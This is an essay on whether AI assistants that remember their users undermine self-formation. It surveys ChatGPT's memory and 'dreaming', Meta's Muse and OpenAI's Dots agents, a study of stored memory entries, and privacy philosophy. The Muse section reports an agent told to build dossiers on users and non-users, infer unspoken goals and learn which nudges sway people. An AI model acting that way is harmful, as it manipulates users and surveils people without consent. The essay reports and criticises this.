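# Does a personal AI with total memory of its user erode self-formation?

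## What remembering assistants keep, and what self-formation means

A remembering assistant is an AI assistant that carries information about its user from one conversation to later ones. OpenAI's ChatGPT gained this ability in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and Meta added versions of it to their assistants within about a year. Each assistant stores a profile of its user, made up of the facts, summaries and inferences it uses in its answers. At first the profile was little more than a list of notes. By the end of 2026 the leading products kept a running summary that software rewrote in the background from chats, files and connected accounts such as email.

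Such a profile may affect self-formation, the process by which a person tries out, revises and comes to own beliefs, commitments and a sense of who they are. People have always done this among others who remember them, but friends forget most of what they hear, and a diary gives no advice. A remembering assistant both keeps a lasting record and answers questions about work, love, health and politics. Writers on privacy, identity and technology disagree about whether that combination gives people more or less room to experiment and change.

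### How an assistant remembers

A large language model, the program that writes the assistant's answers, retains nothing from one conversation to the next. Training fixes its parameters, and it then works with the text it receives: the user's latest message, earlier turns of the same chat, and any text the company's software adds. Memory is part of this added text. The service stores text about the user outside the model and, when some of it seems relevant to a new conversation, adds it to the model's input along with the question. A stored line such as "the user is vegetarian" then has much the same effect as if the user had just typed it.

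An assistant's memory works in four stages. Capture is recording something the user says or does. Retention is keeping it as the original chat, a separate note or a line in a summary. Inference is concluding something from it that the user may never have said. Reuse is bringing the stored item into a later answer.

Suppose a woman asks an assistant, over one week in March, how divinity schools differ, what they cost and whether people enter them at forty. The service records her questions and keeps them in her chat history. A background process infers that she is considering the ministry and adds this to her profile. In September she asks how to handle a dispute with her manager, and the assistant uses that inference to suggest that the job may no longer fit her calling. A company can change any one of these stages without changing the others. It could keep every chat and never bring one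 up again, or add an inference to the profile and delete the message it came from.

### ChatGPT, from saved notes to "dreaming"

OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's memory twice. In OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post on the version of June 2026, the company describes all three designs.

ChatGPT's original memory feature, saved memories, dates from April 2024. ChatGPT wrote short notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In an early example from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, a kindergarten teacher with 25 students prefers 50-minute lessons and no longer has to repeat this when asking for lesson plans. Users could read the list of notes and delete any of them. The list left out details that nobody had thought to save, and the notes went out of date.

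In April 2025 OpenAI let the model draw on past chats as well as the list. A background process, which the company named dreaming, went through many conversations and wrote up what seemed useful, so a detail mentioned in passing could enter the profile without the user asking. OpenAI kept the list because dreaming did not yet work well enough alone. The June 2026 version builds the whole memory through dreaming. It went first to paying users in the United States, and a roughly fivefold cut in computing cost made it affordable to offer on the free plan.

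With dreaming, the profile changes over time without the user's involvement. OpenAI's example is a note that a user is going to Singapore in July, which the software rewrites after the trip to record that the user went there in July 2026. Without this update, the assistant would go on recommending restaurants in the wrong country. The software can make the update because a trip has an end date. There is no such date for losing a faith or abandoning an ambition, so the profile can register the change only if something in a later chat reveals it.

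OpenAI also shows how reusing memories changes an answer, with the example of a user who wants a plan for a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests the waterfront, the old Chinese, Malay and Indian quarters, and meals at hawker centres, the city's halls of street-food stalls. With memory, it plans the trip around wildlife and photography, ranks the hawker centres last because the user dislikes cramped seating, and advises against a packed day in the famous districts. OpenAI presents the second plan as better, and for a tired business traveller it probably is. The example also shows, on a small scale, how stored preferences determine which options a person sees first.

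Users can inspect the profile on a page called the memory summary, and a list of sources under an answer shows some of the chats, files or emails behind it. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may leave out details that are of minor relevance or unsuitable for a summary, as well as details from sources that have no entry of their own, and the list of sources "may not show every factor that shaped a response". Google has added a similar summary page to Gemini, as Ellis explained in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (2026). In *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, published in Tom's Guide, the journalist Amanda Caswell wrote that a user can spot and delete a wrong fact in seconds, whereas a wrong assumption by the software can affect every later answer and is the hardest thing to see.

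### Agents and connected accounts

Chats alone give an uneven picture of a person, and in 2026 the companies began collecting information from more sources. In May, ChatGPT's default model began drawing on uploaded files and, for users who connect it, Gmail, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). In August, OpenAI added Computer History, an optional feature that turns activity on a Mac into memories.

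Personal agents go further, because they keep working while the user is away. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 and presented it in *Introducing Muse* (2026) as an agent that suggests ideas unprompted and helps people meet their goals. OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots. Each Dot has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and monitors ongoing work in the background, as Keverenge reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). In one demonstration, a Dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and offers two meals for delivery. A new Dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to its $20-a-month plan, as Bonifacic reported in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (2026).

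Muse is the clearest case of wide capture leading to inference. Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examines the agent's internal instructions, which users can open among its files. Every hour Muse updates pages about its user and the people who appear in the user's messages, including people who have never used Muse. The pages cover how the user and each contact met, what they disagree about, and the alliances within their social circle. Each night the agent analyses the day's conversations. Its instructions are to infer goals that users "have not said out loud" and to work out which prompts affect them. One sample entry reads "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM". Meta did not dispute the findings, and replied that each person decides how much access Muse gets. The instructions are good evidence of what Meta wants the agent to do, but not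 of how accurate its guesses are.

None of these products has total memory, which would mean keeping and being able to use everything its user has said or done within its reach. OpenAI states on its help page that ChatGPT's memory does not retain every detail of every conversation. A Dot works only across the apps its owner connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Computer History is off by default and can draw only on activity it has captured, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. 9to5Mac reported that it takes no screenshots or sound recordings and skips private browsing. All of these systems miss most face-to-face conversations and most thoughts that people don't type.

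Still, the profile is more selective than the archive underneath. Chats stay in a user's history until the user deletes them, and OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on how much of that history ChatGPT can reference. A future version of dreaming could therefore draw conclusions from an old chat that the present version did not use.

### From saved repetition to "being known"

As memory grew, the companies changed how they described it to customers. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) traces the change through their announcements. In February 2024 OpenAI promised that memory "saves you from having to repeat information". In April 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that its Copilot assistant "remembers not just what you said, but who you are". Six days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, looked forward to systems that "get to know you over your life",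 and by the end of the month Meta was advertising its app as "built to get to know you". In May Altman used the phrase "your life just keeps appending", which comes close to describing total memory.

The 2026 launches made similar claims. In an essay quoted in Ortutay's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about". One heading in OpenAI's *Introducing dots* is "Dots are an extension of you".

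Gaertner objects that knowing someone is what a friend does, and a friend also forgets, misremembers and checks in. The product keeps a log, much of which is a system's inference about what the user meant. Gaertner thinks the wording matters because it shapes what people think they are handing over. Gaertner also grants that marketing copy is no guide to how the systems work, and that a working mother with two children and a business finds it a real relief not to explain herself every time. Companies now claim to know the user, which is a much larger claim than the older one of saving time, though they still make both. OpenAI's own demonstrations of dreaming concern camera equipment, holidays and takeaway food.

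### What 2,050 memory entries contain

Outsiders can rarely check whether a stored profile holds anything like "who you are", because the companies keep the data. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines data donated by 80 regular ChatGPT users, who had requested it under the GDPR, the European data protection law that entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. Each donor had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The researchers searched the files for traces of "bio", the internal tool ChatGPT uses to save memories, and found 2,050 entries from 65 donors. The conversations in question contained 22,971 user messages, so about one message in eleven led to an entry.

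The researchers searched the messages that triggered the memory entries for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that", and found an explicit request behind only 84 entries, or 4%. The search may have missed some requests, particularly because the listed terms are English and 30 of the 65 donors wrote mainly in other languages. The low figure doesn't indicate a malfunction, since OpenAI's rules allow ChatGPT to save useful details unasked. But it does mean that users shaped ChatGPT's account of them mainly by talking, and seldom by deciding what should go into it.

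The team then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort the entries by content. It marked 28% as containing personal data as the GDPR defines it, such as names or details of a person's economic and social identity, and 7% as containing data the GDPR specially protects, most often about health. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asks, yet 35% of the donors had health information in memory. The 28% is rough because the model and the human annotators agreed on average only 74% of the time in a sample of 100 entries.

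The same model found psychological content in 52% of the entries, and here it agreed with the annotators 93% of the time. The researchers used seven categories from research on how people understand other minds. Desires appeared in 73% of the psychological entries, intentions in 16%, emotions in 14% and beliefs in 11%. According to the entries, one user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions", and another has "a strong desire to make meaningful changes in his life". The 52% should be read with some caution because the desires category includes ordinary preferences, so a taste in restaurants could count alongside a wish to live differently. Even so, the entries record aims, which a person has to revise in order to change direction, far more often than passing moods. This fits OpenAI's stated policy of storing durable details.

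The researchers describe 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what users said. They based this figure on the words shared between each entry and the user's full history, which includes earlier memories that ChatGPT wrote. The overlap falls to 47% when the comparison uses only the message that triggered the entry. The team also had GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from the conversation. It rated 77% as things the user had said outright or in other words, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the ratings were low because GPT-4o could not see files the user had uploaded. In other cases, ChatGPT had turned a question into a description of the person who asked it. When one donor asked for bands like Nirvana, it recorded "User likes Nirvana". When another asked what a sentence by Schopenhauer meant, it recorded that the user was exploring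 the philosopher's concept of the subject.

These findings cover the older saved-memory tool. A process that works through whole chat histories may well store more, and the study gives a hint of how much more. While developing a tool that rewords queries to keep personal details out of memory, the researchers had other models imitate ChatGPT's note-taking on about 13,600 of the donors' messages, roughly 60% of the total. The share of entries with psychological content rose to between 55% and 59%, and the share with personal data to between 32% and 35%. Both shares may be too high, because the researchers had first removed most of the messages in which they found nothing sensitive. The sample is also narrow, since 58 of the 80 donors were men and nearly all lived in the United States or Europe. The files show only what ChatGPT wrote down, not how later answers used it or whether it affected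 the people it described.

### Three abilities, four stages

Self-formation rests on three abilities. The first is to experiment, which means trying out a belief, a role or a way of speaking before committing to it. A teenager might argue for a politics she does not hold, or a man of fifty might sign up for a theology class. The second is to revise, which means being able to drop or change a belief or role without so much difficulty or risk that one keeps it out of prudence or habit. The third is to own the result. People own a commitment when they have weighed it, would stand by it, and can recognise it as theirs rather than as something others assigned them.

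These abilities can fail separately. Someone may experiment freely but find that nobody lets her take anything back. Someone else may change his mind every month, each time adopting whatever the last persuasive source suggested. Anyone who claims that remembering assistants erode self-formation therefore has to specify which ability suffers, and by how much, compared with life among people, diaries and search engines that also keep records. Showing that an assistant influences its user is not enough, since parents, friends and books influence everyone. Nor is it enough to show a breach of privacy, which can be a serious wrong and still leave the victim as able to change as before.

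The main positions in the dispute concern different stages of machine memory, as the example of the woman who asked about divinity schools shows. Those who think people need unobserved space, where nobody who could hold them to their words is watching or recording, object to capture, because she may never ask if she expects a record. Those who think people need to be forgotten can accept that she asked and that a machine answered. They object to retention, because the machine would still remember in September what she asked one week in March. Defenders of a full record think retention and reuse help her, because she could look back and find that the idea has returned every spring for six years. Those who put control first care most, at every stage, about whether the decisions are made by her or by a company that may profit from the profile. They would worry most about the line on her calling,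 an inference that she did not write and may not find in the summary.

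## The case that people need unobserved space to form a self

The objection to capture rests on arguments much older than AI assistants. Since the 1960s, a number of philosophers and legal scholars have held that privacy does more than keep embarrassing facts from spreading, because people become who they are partly in unobserved space. Most of these writers were concerned with observation by neighbours, governments and advertisers. Their arguments apply to a remembering assistant only if it takes away that space, and they differ on whether better privacy settings would restore it.

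### Six months of religious doubt

A hypothetical user, a man of thirty-five, teaches Sunday school in the church he grew up in. In January he starts asking an assistant about questions that have bothered him for years, such as who wrote the Gospels and why a good God would let children die of cancer. In February he asks for the best case for atheism and agrees with most of it. In April his father falls ill, and he starts praying again and asks about Quaker worship. By the end of June he has more or less decided what he believes, but he has told nobody at home. The assistant has kept every chat, and since March its profile of him has included the line "User is losing his religious faith".

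The man is invented, but Dash and colleagues found real profiles in which ChatGPT had turned a question into a description of the person who asked it.

The argument that this record costs him something has seven steps, though no single author states all of them:

1. Nobody starts out with a finished self. People arrive at their convictions by trying some out.
2. Trying out a conviction means saying and doing things that one may later disown.
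3. People do this less freely when someone who could hold them to it is watching or recording.
4. People therefore need some unobserved space in order to form a self.
5. A remembering assistant records the trying out, in a place where people now do a good deal of it.
6. Settings for viewing, correcting and deleting the record do not give the space back.
7. A remembering assistant therefore leaves people less room to form a self.

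If people experiment less freely when observed, they need some unobserved space to do it well, though they may still form a self without it. Estimating how much self-formation would suffer requires evidence about how far people hold back from lawful acts or speech when they believe someone is watching (known as chilling effects), and about whether they react to a machine as they would to a person.

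### What scrutiny does to a person

The philosopher Stanley Benn defended the premise about watching in *Privacy, freedom, and respect for persons* (1984), an essay first published in 1971. He begins with two senses of "private". A couple who go into the bushes do something in private only if nobody sees them. A private room stays private even when an intruder walks in, because "private" here means that others ought not to look without consent. The man's doubts are private in this second sense, so they stay private when he types them into a company's product, and the company still isn't free to explore them.

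Benn also argued that watching someone can be wrong even when it does them no further harm. He saw a person as a chooser, who steers a course through life and corrects it as mistakes come to light, and he thought scrutiny interferes with this. Borrowing from Jean-Paul Sartre, he described how people who discover they are being watched start to see themselves through the watcher's eyes, as objects with a fixed character and predictable behavior. Secret watching interferes differently, because the person goes on choosing with a false picture of the situation.

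None of this depends on the man fearing exposure. Even if he is certain that his pastor will never see the chats, he may read in his profile in March that he is losing his faith and begin to think of himself as a lapsing believer rather than someone with questions. Benn argued for a presumption against uninvited watching, which good reasons can outweigh. The man opened the conversation himself, so the argument has most force against the inference about his faith, which he did not invite.

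Alan Westin, a lawyer and political scientist, explained in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) why people need to say things they may later disown. He listed four functions of privacy: personal autonomy, emotional release, self-evaluation, and limited and protected communication. Autonomy, for Westin, included being able to test ideas and change one's mind before going public, without ridicule or penalty. Self-evaluation covers the time people need to make sense of events and to judge when a private thought is ready to share. The man is doing this in April. Limited and protected communication covers confidences shared with a doctor, a priest or a friend, so Westin's unobserved space could include two people. A conversation with an assistant might qualify if the assistant kept confidences as reliably as a priest does.

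Jeffrey Reiman's essay "Privacy, Intimacy, and Personhood" (1976) is about how privacy helps form the person who holds the convictions. Reiman disputed the view that privacy matters because friendship and love depend on sharing what we withhold from everyone else, arguing that a prisoner in solitary confinement has no friendships to protect but still has a claim to privacy. He defined privacy as a social ritual that confers on an individual a "moral title to his existence", as quoted in Kahn's *Privacy as a Legal Principle of Identity Maintenance*. Parents perform this ritual when they knock before entering a child's room, as do adults when they look away from a neighbour's open letter. The child learns from it that her body and thoughts are her own, and the neighbour, who already knew that his were, has this confirmed. The conference paper *A Theory of Privacy* takes up the argument and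 adds that a person must recognise both their ability and their moral right to shape their own destiny.

Reiman's argument is about the ability to regard a commitment as one's own. It has little force for a man of thirty-five, who learned long ago that his beliefs are his to settle and is unlikely to doubt it because of one more record. It would have more force for a child who had talked to an assistant with memory since the age of six and had seldom worked through a worry without the software storing it.

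### Breathing room for an unfinished self

The legal scholar Julie Cohen argues in *What Privacy Is For* (2013) that privacy's defenders have invited the obvious reply to Benn and Westin, that an adult with a mind of his own can put up with some watching. Privacy seems old-fashioned in policy debates, and it loses whenever legislators balance it against security, efficiency or innovation. Cohen blames the picture of the self that legal scholars inherited from liberal political theory. In that picture, each person has an autonomous core that would remain if all outside influence were removed, and already has the capacity to reason and choose. Privacy then protects a self that is already formed. Losing it may sometimes deter people from using their liberties, but their capacity for choice survives, so privacy looks like a comfort that society can trade away.

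According to Cohen, that self does not exist. People are born into a web of relationships, practices and beliefs, and they slowly differentiate themselves from it, beginning in early childhood. Even the Sunday school teacher's standards for judging his church came partly from that church. Cohen places selfhood between the experience of choosing for oneself and the fact of social shaping, so she does not treat people as mere products of their society. Whether they develop independent minds and strong ties to others depends on which constraints they meet and how restrictive those constraints are. She keeps the liberal self as an ideal that people can approach, chiefly because she values its independent judgement. But if nobody is born with that independence, a society that removes the conditions for acquiring it will have fewer independent people.

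Privacy is one of those conditions. Cohen defines it as "breathing room to engage in socially situated processes of boundary management". Boundary management is the everyday practice of deciding who sees which side of oneself. People who confide in a stranger on a plane do not think they have told their employer, and a theory that treats information as either secret or public can't explain why. People usually manage these boundaries in the company of others. The man does so when he is devout with his pupils, noncommittal with his wife and sceptical with a colleague. He can still change how each of them sees him, as he does when he tells the colleague a little more in May.

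Cohen calls everyday practice playful in two senses. People find inventive ways around the rules and roles that confront them, as the man does when he takes the atheist's side for an evening to find out how it feels. They also make use of accidents, the unexpected meetings and juxtapositions that open directions they would not have looked for. The man's interest in the Quakers might begin with a guest at a wedding or a leaflet meant for the previous tenant. Someone who is still forming a self can't plan every step, because he may develop interests that he would not now think to pursue.

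Cohen worries most about an environment that removes such accidents. She uses the term modulation for a process in which a system keeps adjusting its attention to people in response to their behaviour, by a logic they don't control. People seek it out because personalised services are convenient, and each adjustment plays to an inclination they already have while nudging it in a profitable direction. Cohen compares the modulated society to a rheostat, the device in a dimmer switch, which keeps each person's surroundings at a comfortable level. She argues that citizens need some discomfort, or they lose the motive to improve anything. In the man's case, an assistant that has classified him as having lost his faith might answer his questions from March onwards with sympathetic material for people leaving religion. Even if he didn't notice or mind, he would be less likely in April to come across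 something that didn't fit that classification.

This broadens the premise about watching, because Benn's scrutiny works largely through people's awareness of it, while modulation also affects users who never think about the record. Evidence that people feel relaxed with an assistant would therefore not answer Cohen, but evidence that its answers stay varied would. She offers little support for her claim. She calls it "simply silly" to suppose that innovation would continue unchilled under pervasive surveillance, but she doesn't measure any effect. Her examples from 2013 also come mainly from targeted advertising, search and social networks, where the company decides what to show, whereas an assistant takes requests and the man can always ask it for the other side.

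Cohen (2019), in *Turning Privacy Inside Out*, thinks that automated systems disrupt the way people acquire a sense of self. People do this by imagining how others see them, but the logic of these systems is so alien that nobody can imagine their perspective. Siri and Alexa make the problem worse because they have names and are presented as single companions, unlike the computer in Star Trek, which the crew simply call "computer". Cohen wrote before software could hold long conversations about difficult subjects, and users of current assistants may well find it easy to imagine a perspective behind the answers. The danger for them would be imagining it wrongly, and mistaking a guess about what they want to hear for the judgement of someone who has got to know them.

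### More than one possible reading

The idea of an unfinished self also appears in work on machine learning. In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, Mireille Hildebrandt (2019) uses the American philosopher George Herbert Mead's distinction between "I" and "me". The "me" is the person as described by others or by their own reflection. The "I" does the reflecting. It can never capture itself in a description, because every attempt produces another "me". People learn who they are from how others address them, but no description determines how they will respond to it.

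Hildebrandt calls the self incomputable for this reason. She means that software can compute a person's interactions in many ways, each yielding a different possible identity, not that each person has a small secret core that data cannot reach. People develop agency by having to find a path among these possible identities. The man's messages fit someone who is leaving religion, someone who is looking for a better one, and a conscientious teacher preparing for hard questions from teenagers. An assistant that keeps one reading and builds its later answers on it takes some of this choice away, even if the reading was right. Hildebrandt points out that manipulation doesn't require correct inferences, only that someone believes they are correct and rearranges a person's surroundings accordingly.

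She mentions mathematical limits on machine learning, but she rests her case on the difference between describing a person and being the one who has to decide, so better prediction would not refute her. Her argument fits current assistants less neatly than the scoring systems of 2019. She says the ambiguity of natural language helps keep several identities open, and assistants now write much of their profiles in ordinary sentences. The man has more to dispute in "losing his religious faith" than he would in a number, and he can ask the assistant to interpret the same messages differently.

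In *Temporal selves under siege*, the communication scholars Baruh and Popescu propose a "right to becoming", which would protect how people connect who they were with who they are and who they hope to be. Following the sociologists Mustafa Emirbayer and Ann Mische, they divide agency into reviving selected patterns from the past, judging between the courses of action open now, and imagining possible futures. The man does all three when he recalls how he prayed as a boy, decides whether to teach this Sunday, and tries to picture Christmas without church. Baruh and Popescu argue that algorithms can interfere with each of these by selecting which memories come up, steering attention, and directing people along the paths that a model predicts for them.

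They also treat autonomy as a skill, which people learn by reflecting, choosing and making mistakes where they have enough protection to explore. Lost practice would then add up, a consequence of the first premise that the other authors leave implicit. Someone who had always worked through doubts with a system that anticipated the next step might be worse at working through them by the age of fifty. The essay presents such effects as possibilities and offers no measurements.

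### Would control over the record be enough?

Writers on this question disagree most sharply about an assistant that lets its user see everything it has stored or inferred, permanently delete any of it, and keep the rest from everyone else.

In *Privacy as a Human Right* (2017), the philosopher Beate Roessler defines privacy as control over others' access to oneself, including one's home, data and decisions, such as which church to join. She argues that people need this control to live autonomously. Her definition is partly an answer to Judith Jarvis Thomson, who argued in 1975 that the right to privacy is only a bundle of other rights, such as the right to property. Roessler replies that these rights are united by an interest in living autonomously, free from several kinds of intrusion. Westin, too, defined privacy as a claim to determine when, how and to what extent others learn about oneself.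 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in a 1983 ruling on the census, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Privacy*. It held that people who cannot tell who knows what about them are less free to make their own plans and decisions.

On this view the man keeps his unobserved space as long as his control is real, which for Roessler means he must be able to control access as well as authorised to do so. ChatGPT may show its users only part of what shapes an answer, so they fall short of her standard. She could accept that today's assistants take away some of the man's unobserved space while denying that every assistant with memory must do so.

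Cohen thinks control over personal data fails in practice. Privacy notices are too vague to inform anyone's consent, and learning systems use what people disclose to infer what they withhold. She imagines a grocery chain that is allowed to use its customers' purchase records only for compatible purposes, such as food coupons. The restriction would have to apply to the records wherever they went and limit every inference anyone might draw from them, and enforcing it would take even more monitoring.

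Cohen's earlier article contains a deeper objection, which would hold even if the controls worked. Users who refine their settings give better input to the system that tailors their surroundings. If the man changes "losing his religious faith" to "interested in Quaker worship", the record becomes more accurate and the assistant can fit its answers to him more closely. Cohen argues that privacy exists only where such tailoring has gaps. She therefore asks regulators to preserve what she calls semantic discontinuity, the breaks between technical and institutional systems that keep the contexts of a person's life separate.

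Baruh and Popescu side with her, although they take much of their idea of autonomy from Roessler. They observe that companies usually offer consent on take-it-or-leave-it terms, and that an algorithm's conclusions often go beyond anything the user agreed to share. This is an objection to relying on control over raw data, but it applies much less to the imagined assistant, whose user can also delete the conclusions.

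Hildebrandt is somewhere between the two camps. She does not want to ban machine learning, but she wants people to have a practical right to reject computation or to have software compute them in alternative ways. She also wants the people a system affects to have a say in what it optimises. These are forms of control, but their purpose is to maintain several descriptions of a person, whereas a user who only corrected their profile would still leave the assistant with only one description.

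Lowry Pressly's book *The Right to Oblivion* (2024) goes further than any of them. According to Skinner-Thompson's (2025) review, Pressly objects that treating privacy as control assumes the information already exists and only then asks who should manage it. By oblivion he means a condition in which there is nothing to know about a matter, "only ambiguity and potential". In February it may have been neither true nor false that the man was losing his faith. Once the assistant writes the line, he has something to confirm, correct, protect or delete. Even perfect control over the line does not undo the fact that a conclusion has been drawn about him.

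This objection also applies to diaries, which turn a passing doubt into a written statement but have long helped people work out what they believe. Pressly may accept the comparison, since on Skinner-Thompson's reading his idea of oblivion extends to self-knowledge, and not having all the answers about oneself is part of growing up and moving on. Anyone who thinks diaries are harmless needs a further reason to worry about the assistant, such as a company holding the record or software acting on it. A defender of control can reply that these problems concern who holds the record and what they may do with it.

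Skinner-Thompson admires the book but finds two things missing. Pressly treats privacy as equally important to everyone, although exposure does far more damage to marginalized people, including immigrants and queer people. If his doubts were exposed, the teacher might face some awkwardness on Sundays, but someone else could lose a job or a home over the same doubts. Pressly also concentrates on the individual and neglects the private spaces that groups need. Skinner-Thompson cites Cohen in support of this second point, since Cohen has urged privacy scholars to stop thinking of the self as something that develops in solitude.

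### Selves formed under the eyes of others

If selves develop in company, it is unclear why they would need unobserved space. For much of history people grew up in crowded houses, among relatives and neighbours who knew their private affairs, and they still formed convictions and sometimes changed them. In Mead's theory, on which Hildebrandt relies, the attention of others is part of the self. A man who discusses his doubts with his wife and a patient friend may end up with firmer beliefs than one who works through them in secret.

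Cohen can accept nearly all of this, since she rejects the liberal idea of the self on the same grounds. Because family, language and community shape everyone, it matters how tightly they do so. She writes that privacy "inheres in the interstices of social shaping", the places where the shaping is incomplete. Where people can manage their boundaries there is "play in the joints", and their development does not have to follow the community's values. People could have unobserved space in this sense without a private room. A villager could walk in the fields or visit a cousin in the next valley, and different neighbours saw different sides of him, though few of them wrote down what they saw.

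History gives the reply some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a persistent concern for domestic privacy across many periods and cultures, although convention decides where the line between private and public falls. An older entry reports that Westin's survey of animal studies found a desire for privacy in other species too. Neither finding shows that the gaps allowed people to change. But the objection is also weak, because it is based on the selves villagers did form and leaves out the ones they might have formed with more room. A villager who lost his faith, for example, may have kept quiet about it for the rest of his life.

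Feminist critics raise a different difficulty. As Roessler recounts, the rights that kept the state out of the private sphere also seemed to put domestic violence and an unjust division of labour beyond criticism. Although the authorities did not look into homes where this happened, many women in them had little freedom to become anything other than what their husbands expected. Roessler answers with a conception of privacy that protects women and men equally and does not treat the family as a sealed private unit. A home closed to outsiders may still give no privacy to someone who lives there, so anyone who claims that people need unobserved space has to specify who should not be observing them.

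The Sunday school teacher's chats with the assistant are hidden from his wife, his parents and his pastor, the people most likely to hold him to his words. The chats may give him more room than he has ever had. But they also give a company a fuller record of his doubts than any neighbour could have kept, and if he has connected his email and calendar, the assistant brings together parts of his life that in a village would have been scattered across many people's memories. Both effects matter in Cohen's theory, but it includes no way to weigh them against each other. She asks regulators to develop criteria for how much discontinuity is adequate but proposes none herself.

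## The case that people need to be forgotten in order to change

Suppose the Sunday school teacher never felt watched. From January to June he asked the assistant whatever he liked, nobody at home found out, and he decided what he believed. If being watched harms people by making them hold back, the record didn't harm him. But the chats still exist ten years later, when he may be a contented Quaker or a deacon in his old church. Several writers hold that people need their past to fade before they can become someone different, and that a lasting record keeps it from fading. They would object to keeping the record even if everyone had as much unobserved space as they wanted.

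The case usually combines three claims. The first is that other people's forgetting gives us second chances, and the second is that our own forgetting lets us reinterpret our past. The third is that a record can burden the person it describes even if nobody consults it, as long as that person knows it exists. Each claim needs its own evidence, and not all of them apply to an assistant that only its user talks to.

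### Nietzsche on how much past a person can use

Friedrich Nietzsche made the classic version of this argument in 1874, in *On the Use and Abuse of History for Life* (translated by Ian Johnston, 2010). He begins with a grazing herd that forgets each moment as it passes and seems happy. A man watching the herd envies it because he cannot escape his own past. Nietzsche then imagines a person unable to forget anything, who would see everything constantly changing into something else, stop believing in himself, and hardly dare to act. He concludes that no creature can live without forgetting, although animals live with almost no memory.

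Nietzsche considered memory and forgetting equally necessary, in proportions that depend on a person's "plastic force", the ability to grow in one's own way, absorb what has happened and heal from it. Some people have so little of this force that one small injustice ruins them, while others do wicked things and soon have a fairly quiet conscience. The strongest person he could imagine would absorb any amount of history without harm, and would forget whatever they could not absorb. If he is right, no single retention period would suit everyone.

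Nietzsche's account of action connects forgetting to change. When a passion for a woman or a great idea seizes a man, his old values no longer guide him, and he wonders whether he has been foolishly following other people's opinions all along. Nietzsche admits that a man in this state is narrow and ungrateful to the past, but he thinks nobody has ever achieved anything great without it. The Sunday school teacher may need a little of the same blindness to his past to attend his first Quaker meeting. If he had to consider every reason he had ever given for staying at his church, he might not go in.

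People in what Nietzsche calls the antiquarian frame of mind revere the past so much that they treat every old thing as equally important, and so they undervalue whatever is just beginning. A chat archive is similar in that it stores a question about a leaking tap in the same form as a confession of lost faith.

But Nietzsche also described a way of breaking with the past that depends on knowing it well. In what he calls critical history, people put their past on trial and condemn it in order to live. The break is never complete, because they are products of what they condemn. At best they cultivate a second nature to oppose the first and give themselves, after the fact, a past they would rather have come from. He warns that second natures are usually weaker, though he finds it consoling that every first nature was once a second one. People can't judge a past they have lost, so Nietzsche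 only partly supports those who want records to disappear.

He was criticizing German education, which he thought stuffed people with knowledge of foreign ages that they had no use for, and he said he drew mostly on his own experience. The idea that applies best to a personal AI is that the past harms people when they have more of it before them than they can use. For the user, it therefore matters how much of the record the assistant brings up, and when.

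### Second chances from other people

In his 2007 working paper *Useful Void*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger applied the argument to digital storage. For millennia, he wrote, remembering was hard and forgetting was easy, so people forgot by default. Cheap storage and effortless retrieval have reversed this. People now keep all their digital photos, even the bad ones, because choosing which to delete takes too long.

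His book *Delete* followed in 2009. It opens with two cases, in a passage that the public broadcaster VPM published as *Excerpt* (2009). Stacy Snyder, a 25-year-old trainee teacher, had passed all her exams when her university refused her a teaching certificate in 2006 because of a photo on her MySpace page. It showed her in a pirate's hat, drinking from a plastic cup, with the caption "drunken pirate". Search engines had already catalogued the page, so it was too late to take the photo down. She sued and lost. Andrew Feldmar, a Vancouver psychotherapist in his late sixties, had crossed the US border more than a hundred times before a guard looked him up online that same year. The guard found a 2001 journal article in which Feldmar mentioned taking LSD in the 1960s. Officials held him for four hours, took his fingerprints and barred him from the country.

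Snyder's trouble was that the university saw a joke she had meant for her friends. The photo was still on her own page, so her case has little to do with the passage of time. Feldmar's case fits the argument much better, because the offence was almost forty years old and he had taken no drugs since 1974. But he had changed while still remembering the offence, and had even published an account of it, so he only needed the guard not to hold it against him.

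Forgiveness seems to need memory, which is a difficulty for the claim about second chances. A woman who has completely forgotten an injury has nothing to forgive. The philosopher Jean Hampton, whom the journal Azure quotes, wrote that a forgiver "forgets" a wrong only in the sense that she stops letting it intrude. In an excerpt from his book *The End of Memory*, the theologian Miroslav Volf (2007) gives forgetting a larger role. He imagines a woman whom Faust has wronged, and who gives him both forgiveness and "non-remembrance", though still by her own choice.

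If Hampton is right, people can give second chances while remembering everything, if they don't bring it up or act on it. Such a second chance may even be worth more, because the giver knows what they are overlooking. But it depends on goodwill, which Feldmar could not expect from a stranger with a search engine. Forgetting protects people from those who would never forgive them. Some legal rules provide this protection deliberately. Jean-François Blanchette, who reviewed *Delete*, mentions the limits lawmakers put on the use of juvenile crime and bankruptcy records, partly to bring people back into social and economic life.

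Little of this applies to a truly private assistant. The teacher's wife and pastor never knew of his doubts, so they have nothing to forget. He would need others to forget if the record leaked, or if the company used it to gain an advantage over him. In the past, both sides' memories would have faded, which would have limited that advantage.

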